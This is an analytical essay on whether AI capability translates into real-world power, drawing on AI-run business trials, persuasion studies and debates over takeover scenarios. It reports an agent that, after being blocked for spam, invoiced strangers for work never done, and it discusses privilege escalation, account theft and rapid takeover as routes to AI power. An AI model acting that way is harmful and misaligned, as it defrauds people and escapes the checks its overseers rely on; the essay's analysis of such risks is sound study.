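All 15 AI-run businesses described in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, because the ranking was based on profit and it had spent the least. Claude made $698 in sales but spent more than that to get them. According to the report, Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable course, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

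Astra's caution may have been sensible in a three-day contest, but a business that never looks for customers won't grow large. Claude's approach might have made money over a longer period, if the advertising had brought customers back or the model had learned which advertisements worked. Many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a similar difficulty with an existing product. GPT-5.6 Sol took over a simple iPhone app with 61 users and had $350, a computer and 24 hours to grow the business. It made several useful improvements to the app, which was the easier part of the job. But it had no audience to show the app to, and it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

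The same company gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned any revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 spam emails. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done. It sent most of the $12,431 in such invoices, all of which the company cancelled immediately. Another model chose to stay idle for more than 40 hours. The models spent about $360 on real transactions, while the computing for their reasoning cost around $2,800.

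These failures came partly from bad judgement, since knowing not to invoice strangers who owe nothing doesn't require a large audience. They also show how hard it is to start without a reputation. An established firm could send a truthful email to its own customers and expect some to read it.

AI agents have done better in businesses where somebody else supplied the premises and the customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that Claude could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but that the first phase wasn't profitable because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but the companies had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

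By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. People still filled the machines, and the agents could pay them to do so, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs later put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks favourably. But Andon Labs had signed the lease, and the novelty of an AI-run café can attract customers that an ordinary one would not.

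### Trading and freelance work

Trading seems a better test of intelligence alone, since a trader with a computer and an account doesn't need to attract customers. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained roughly a fifth and a DeepSeek model had made a small profit. The other four had lost money, including GPT-5, which had lost more than half of its stake.

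Like Suleyman's $1 million test, one short contest can hardly distinguish skill from luck, especially when large bets in a volatile market can produce large gains or losses within days. Bastani and colleagues could detect the link between test scores and investment returns in Sweden because they had records on a very large number of men.

In freelance work, the customer has already said what they want. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects cost an average of about $630. Human evaluators compared each agent's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of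 the projects.

That result dates from October 2025, so it is weak evidence of what models released a year later can do. But the models of the time often produced incomplete or poor-quality files even when they had the instructions and materials, so finding customers was not their only obstacle to earning money. Better models could earn more from such work without any more money or contacts.

### Changing people's minds

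Influence over people can bring in money, help and permission, and AI systems have had more success at influencing people than at business. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them, the researchers couldn't distinguish its performance from human opponents'.

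A far larger set of experiments suggests that personal data explains little of AI persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and asked for their opinions before and after. Personalising the conversation changed the persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average.

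Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, increasing its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. With this training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Instructions about how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent, and the most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

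The two findings on personal data don't necessarily conflict. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among many conditions, so their estimate is imprecise, and they studied debates with an opponent instead of conversations with a chatbot. For political conversations in general, the larger experiments are the better guide. They suggest that AI persuasion depends less on knowing the listener than on producing many relevant claims quickly. The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, so part of the effect came from false or misleading information.

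Elections are a harder test because voters often have firm opinions. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a model that argued for one of the candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

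Because people and models communicated in writing, these results come close to measuring the mental part of charisma. But the researchers recruited and paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, a persuasive model first has to get somebody to talk to it, the same problem the businesses had with customers. People who report an opinion in a survey also may not vote, donate or sign anything because of it.

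### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

An AI model that people use every day already has their attention. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and some said GPT-5 seemed cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back. He later wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

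OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's reactions to its answers, which tends to favour warm and flattering replies. Users became attached to a model that talked this way, and OpenAI, which depends on their subscriptions, reversed its decision to withdraw it. GPT-4o hadn't organised the protest, and nothing suggests that it had a plan to stay in use. GPT-5 scored higher on tests of reasoning but had no such following. In this case, social ties gave the less capable model more influence over its own availability.

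GPT-4o's influence didn't last. In February 2026, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The attachment of a small group had delayed the removal by six months, but it gave GPT-4o no money, legal rights or control over the computers it ran on.

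## What follows for forecasts of AI power?

A forecaster who expects AI systems to beat people on tests of intelligence can't conclude from this alone that the systems will gain power over people. The forecaster would also need separate evidence that the systems can use the abilities tests measure to gain money, authority and control of machines faster than the people who already have these things can respond. This may be true of sufficiently capable systems.

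### From test scores to power

The argument that leaves this claim out has three steps:

1. AI systems will surpass people on tests of intelligence.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
3. Therefore, AI systems will surpass people at achieving goals, and will get their way when people want something else.

The first two steps are each reasonable, but they use "intelligence" differently. In step 1 it means what tests measure, such as solving puzzles or writing code, while in step 2 it means everything that helps an agent reach its goals, including money. Suppose laboratory tests show that one cyclist in a race has the fittest heart and lungs, and a commentator defines fitness as the ability to win races. It doesn't follow that this cyclist will win, because the tests didn't measure bicycles, tactics or teammates.

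Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the risk that AI systems will escape human control, has faced a similar complaint. One critic argued that the book needs different senses of "intelligence" at different points, and found three: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. If intelligence is a single quantity, we can easily imagine a system using its intelligence to increase its intelligence, faster and faster. But a high number on one scale doesn't guarantee what Bostrom calls the "cognitive superpowers" (improving one's own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity). Only the first sense includes all of these, and in that sense there may be no single thing for the system to improve.

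One reader replied that a system could improve several abilities at once. The critic answered that this makes rapid growth less likely, and that Bostrom would have to give evidence that a few factors drive most mental abilities.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought the book assumed that a large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a correspondingly large gain in power. MIRI considers this too strong a reading, unless "intelligence" is just a name for one kind of power, in which case the assumption is trivially true. It also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". In David Chalmers's version, people create systems that program better than they do, those systems create still better programmers, and various reasoning abilities improve along with programming.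 This answers the complaint that the argument treats intelligence as a single scale, but it doesn't explain how better reasoning leads to power.

Bostrom didn't trust test scores. He wrote that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do", because it might have special methods for solving typical test questions and not much else.

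The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that tested ability converts into resources fast enough, but each part of that premise could be false. The tests have to cover the abilities that win money and trust, those abilities have to work for a system that starts with little, and the gains have to come before rivals react. The gains also have to go to the AI system, because if its owner keeps all the profits, only the owner becomes more powerful. In the trials described earlier, AI systems did much better at changing people's opinions than at running real businesses, so ability seems to convert more easily into some resources than others.

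### Stalin, the physicists and the copies

Patel wrote in May 2026 that, by his own definition of intelligence, Joseph Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Someone could avoid this conclusion by redefining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts and shapes, but the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill. Patel suspected that extreme power might correlate even less with that skill than with height.

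He argued that games mislead people about power. Go and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Outside games, he argued, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, which gives him authority.

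Companies train AI systems to be very good at particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and Patel doubted that this kind of improvement was strongly correlated with power. Coding scores could keep rising for years while the systems' ability to win trust hardly changed. He expected automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

He also pointed out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, even though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. An AI system's inventions could likewise make its owner or its country powerful without giving the system much power.

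Much of Stalin's power came with his position, so his example counts against the one-sentence definition but not against Legg and Hutter's formula. His rise from a poor family is better evidence of his abilities, but it is still weak. As one reply to Patel observed, history happened only once, and other driven people might have ended up leading the Soviet Union.

Another reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Gaining power can require a good deal of intelligence even if it also depends on charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. This fits the finding that very few top earners in Finland and Norway had very low test scores. Readers disagreed about whether ten more IQ points would help Trump. One thought they would make him worse at getting power, because he would pause to think and look weak on television.

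Patel conceded that developers could build Trump's skills and drives into a digital mind. According to a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, this matters because one AI system might combine kinds of understanding that are often split between people. A great physicist may understand little about society, while a politician may not know what physics and technology would let him do with his authority. People have to work together to combine their abilities, and whoever directs the group gets the power. The AI system might also have thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals.

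If power comes from getting many people to collaborate, an AI seems able to gain some of it easily by copying itself. Another reader described a single AI as already a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights. Its copies can do the work of employees, who might otherwise quit or disagree, but they can't replace the voters who give a president authority or the court that enforces a contract. The copies also run on computers that somebody else may own.

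Running many copies of itself could still help an AI system win over voters. One reader imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually. That candidate would have a large advantage even if they were no more persuasive than a good human politician. A second reader answered that such reach grows faster than accountability, because voters who hear from an AI agent have no proof of who approved its actions.

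The best objection to Patel is that the institutions that make AI systems smarter also connect them to the economy, research, defence and government. A hospital that wants an AI model to manage its records may well choose the one with the highest test scores, whereas a brilliant student doesn't get control of those records by passing an exam. Tested intelligence may therefore be more closely linked to power in AI systems than it has ever been in people, even if the systems never seek power.

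### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power matters more than intelligence is part of a larger argument about how slowly technology changes society, which they illustrate with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos did little for measured productivity. Factories gained much from them only after their owners had made changes that a better dynamo wouldn't have made for them. The owners had to redesign the whole layout around production lines, which also meant reorganising the work and changing how they hired and trained people.

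Some learning is slow for a similar reason. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and adjustment, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their trials gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on what AI systems can do lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that some of these limits *should* stay outside. They also count AI among the tools that make people powerful, so better AI makes people more capable too. A forecast that compares a future AI system with a person who has no AI therefore exaggerates the gap between AI and people.

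They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A new benchmark record is therefore not evidence against their forecast, but it would be evidence against it if people quickly handed over real work and decisions to AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply on behalf of the team that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes both parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence is not well defined, especially for comparing species. Alexander recalls a half-joking paper that used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint about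 measurement, but it doesn't show how the cleverer party gets its power.

On that question, Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve software that predicts sepsis, yet in one study 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. The users who matter most in his forecast are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can use each new one to help build the next. Once they have superintelligence, he expects it to help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

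Both sides may be right about different obstacles. A very capable system could design a new factory layout, write a permit application and make a good case to the regulator. But it couldn't finish a two-year drug trial in a month, or win a voter's trust by being right about something the voter can't check. A forecaster could list the obstacles between a system and a particular outcome, and ask which ones thinking can reduce.

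Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools also has a limit, because if we always count people and their AI as one unit, every improvement in AI makes people more powerful by definition. For some years, a human and a computer playing chess as a team could beat a computer playing alone, but eventually the human stopped adding anything. A company whose managers approve every suggestion from an AI system has become more productive, but it is doubtful that the managers still hold the power.

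### Better at what?

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a case for AI power that doesn't depend on test scores. They imagined machines that surpass people in manufacturing, harvesting resources, scientific discovery, social charisma and strategic action. They argued that people would have no bargaining position because they could offer nothing that the machines couldn't produce more effectively themselves. Bostrom's list of superpowers supports a similar case, since anyone who far surpassed humanity at strategy, hacking and persuasion would have good ways of getting money and allies.

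One advantage might also lead to others. Bostrom distinguishes systems that think faster than people, systems made of many cooperating minds, and systems that think better. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks each kind is directly good at different tasks but could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. For example, a system that is only fast could use its extra time to design a cleverer one.

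MIRI estimates that AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists was thinking a million times faster could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. But MIRI grants that if a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit the AI more than its speed of thought does.

This version of the argument keeps one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, because it starts with abilities that clearly help in gaining power. But its first step is much harder to establish, because a system's success at mathematics doesn't show that it will have superhuman charisma. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list also mixes skills with possessions. An AI system that knew more about mining than any human would still need a mine to harvest anything.

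The claim about bargaining is also too hasty. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains from employing one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Someone who is better at everything can therefore still benefit from trade. This argument would be weaker if AI systems could make copies of themselves to do the less valuable work, but the copies would need chips and electricity, which people own now. People's bargaining power would depend partly on what they still owned.

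In a reply reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson said that the source of the machines' advantage hardly mattered. He thought we should be concerned that our descendants could have more capacity than we do and different values, whether that capacity comes "from intelligence or raw physical power". He saw this as an old conflict between generations, which faster change makes worse. Readers objected that calling a nuclear weapon our descendant wouldn't tell us how to treat it, and that an AI's values might differ from ours far more than children's differ from their parents'.

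Those objections don't refute Hanson's point about capacity, which is right for judging what an AI system can do today. If a system can hire a thousand people, the effect on its competitors is the same whether it earned the money or got it from its owner. But the source of the money matters for predicting what the system will be able to do later. A system that depends on its owner's bank account loses most of its power when the owner closes the account, while one that earned the money through skill may be able to earn it again.

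Hanson also suspected that "intelligence" in these arguments often means little more than being better. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined somebody who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve her health, wealth, attractiveness and work habits, and then the theory itself. After a few rounds she starts a better business, wins elections or builds a better weapon, and soon she rules the world. The story sounds silly because nobody expects one theory to improve so many different things. Hanson thought that people who feared an intelligence explosion were telling almost the same story. In his view, an intelligent thing has "a great many useful capabilities" rather than one special capability, and improving them all at once is usually slow and difficult.

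He had made a similar comparison with cities the year before. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people there had organised themselves. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and conquer the world with the proceeds. A city works well because people have got many details right.

One reader objected that no mechanism could improve both cups of tea and planets, whereas a common mechanism might well underlie all kinds of intelligent behaviour. Language models have since given this objection some support. Pretraining larger models on more text improved their coding, translation and factual recall together, although nobody had worked out a separate theory of each. But these are all mental tasks, and Hanson's parody still applies to anyone who moves from "better at many mental tasks" to "better at everything that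 brings power" without explaining how one leads to the other.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes what a sudden takeover would require. One AI system and its small team would start with a tiny share of the world's resources. Within days to months, they would have to become better at theft or innovation than everyone else put together, while the rest of the world was also innovating and guarding its property. Hanson listed 15 reasons for doubt, including that humans seem to have outdone other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his wording implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

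Some of Hanson's other assumptions look weaker now. In 2017 he thought that software able to do nearly all jobs was probably centuries away, unless people first learned to copy human brains into computers. The leading AI companies are also no longer small teams with tiny resources. A system that began with one of these companies' computing power, money and customers would need a much smaller leap than the one he described.

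### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

Part of the disagreement comes from treating power as one thing. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes between dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what you want, and gives a historical example of each.

Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, meaning that others backed down when he pressed them. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. His dominance apparently didn't get him good terms of trade.

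Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power, which is the ability to get things by offering something in exchange. Facebook bought his company for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees. Hardly anyone had to obey him, but he could buy almost anything for sale. Wentworth explains that bargaining power usually takes the form of money because, when many people trade many things, everything acquires a price and each person's bargaining power amounts to a single budget.

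During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease that he knew would make them immune. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his authority and wealth. The king couldn't simply have bought protection, because few people knew how to provide it and buyers couldn't tell them from the many charlatans.

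The billion dollars is an example of the second kind of power, and the advantage of intelligence is clearest in the third. Jesty needed only a cow and a correct idea to prevent smallpox. An AI system that could find a cure nobody else had found would have the same kind of power, even with very little money. But that power is narrow, because knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help win a lawsuit, whereas money can pay for either a doctor or a lawyer. Wentworth suggests that a general skill at solving poorly understood problems might be an exception, and would combine especially well with money.

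He doubts that very capable AI systems would rely much on dominance, which he regards as a simple habit that evolved to avoid damaging fights. A commenter disagreed, arguing that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, so it will remain crucial however intelligent the agents are. The commenter added that once AI makes intelligence very cheap, a lack of insight will less often stop people from getting what they want.

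The commenter seems right about dominance. Systrom could keep his money because courts and police would act against anyone who took it. An AI system with a large bank balance would depend on the same protection, and the government providing that protection could also freeze the account. A forecast that an AI system will grow rich therefore doesn't imply that nobody will be able to stop it.

### Power that other people grant

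Much of the power in these examples is *granted*, meaning that it exists because other people, or systems they built, respond to a particular person. A bank's computer responds to a rich customer's password, and an army to its commander's orders. One essay compares such power to owning keys in a world full of locks. The key need not be intelligent, since a password is just a string of characters and the heir to a throne may matter only because they are the heir.

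On this account, intelligence helps an agent gain powers that nobody meant to give it. Computer security specialists call this *privilege escalation*. For example, an intruder with an ordinary account might find a flaw that gives them an administrator's powers. People do something similar when they talk their way past a receptionist or notice a loophole in a contract. An AI system good enough at this could go from very little power to a great deal in one step, without gradually earning money.

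There are reasons to expect such steps to be rare. In most situations, how fast someone's power grows depends mainly on how much they already have, since having money makes it easier to make more. It is hard to think of an individual who has made a sudden leap to dominance since people began dividing resources by rights and permissions. Humans did displace other apes, but those apes had no locks, passwords or courts to protect their resources. Escalation becomes harder the more carefully people secure the things they value.

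Politicians and AI researchers may have different intuitions about how much power intelligence brings because their experience differs. A president has seen how much depends on office, alliances and loyalty, while a self-taught programmer has seen how much a clever person can do without them. Neither has seen an agent far more intelligent than any person, so their experience may mislead both.

### Ten million dollars against ten trillion

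If power grows in proportion to existing power, a late starter can still catch up by growing faster. Suppose an AI system manages a fund of $10 million, and established owners have $10 trillion that grows by 5 per cent a year. The owners begin with a million times as much. If the fund grows at a constant rate *g*, then

**years to catch up = log(1,000,000) / log((1 + g) / 1.05)**

| Growth of the fund | Years to catch up | What each side then has |
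|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent a year | Never | – |
| 20 per cent a year | 103 | About $1,600 trillion |
| 100 per cent a year | 21 | About $28 trillion |
| Tenfold a year | 6 | About $13.5 trillion |

An investor who made 20 per cent every year would be among the best in history, but would still need a century to catch up. A forecast of rapid takeover through ordinary earning must therefore assume growth far faster than successful investors achieve, or a jump of the kind that privilege escalation might provide.

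The starting sum matters far less over long periods than over short ones. At 20 per cent growth, starting with $10 billion instead of $10 million would cut the wait from 103 years to 52. Starting with $10 million and growing at 37 per cent would do the same. But after a single year of tenfold growth, the fund would have $100 million and the owners would still have about 100,000 times as much.

Constant growth is unrealistic, above all at the higher rates. To keep growing tenfold a year, a fund with $13.5 trillion would have to reach $135 trillion the next year, which is roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Long before that, it would run out of bargains and its own purchases would drive up prices. If it grew tenfold a year until it had $1 billion, doubled every year until it had about $1 trillion, and then grew by 20 per cent a year, it would take about 33 years to catch up instead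 of 6.

The owners could also copy the fund's methods or pay for the same AI model. If this raised their growth to 15 per cent while the fund grew at 20, the fund would need about 325 years to catch up, and if both grew at 20 per cent, it never would. An AI system's intelligence might bring it little power of its own mainly because anyone with more money can often rent the same intelligence. This reasoning fails if the best system is not for sale, or if it works less hard for its customers than for itself.

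Growth could also speed up. A fund that spent its profits on better chips and training might earn more on each dollar as it grew, at least for a while. A system that could break into other people's accounts wouldn't need to earn money, though large-scale theft would give others a reason to act against it.

Even after catching up, the fund would have matched its rivals only in bargaining power. The political theorist Steven Lukes warned against equating power with the resources people use to exercise it. The United States had far more money and weapons than North Vietnam and still lost the war. An AI system with $13.5 trillion in accounts that a court could freeze would be less powerful than a government that had the same sum and controlled the court.
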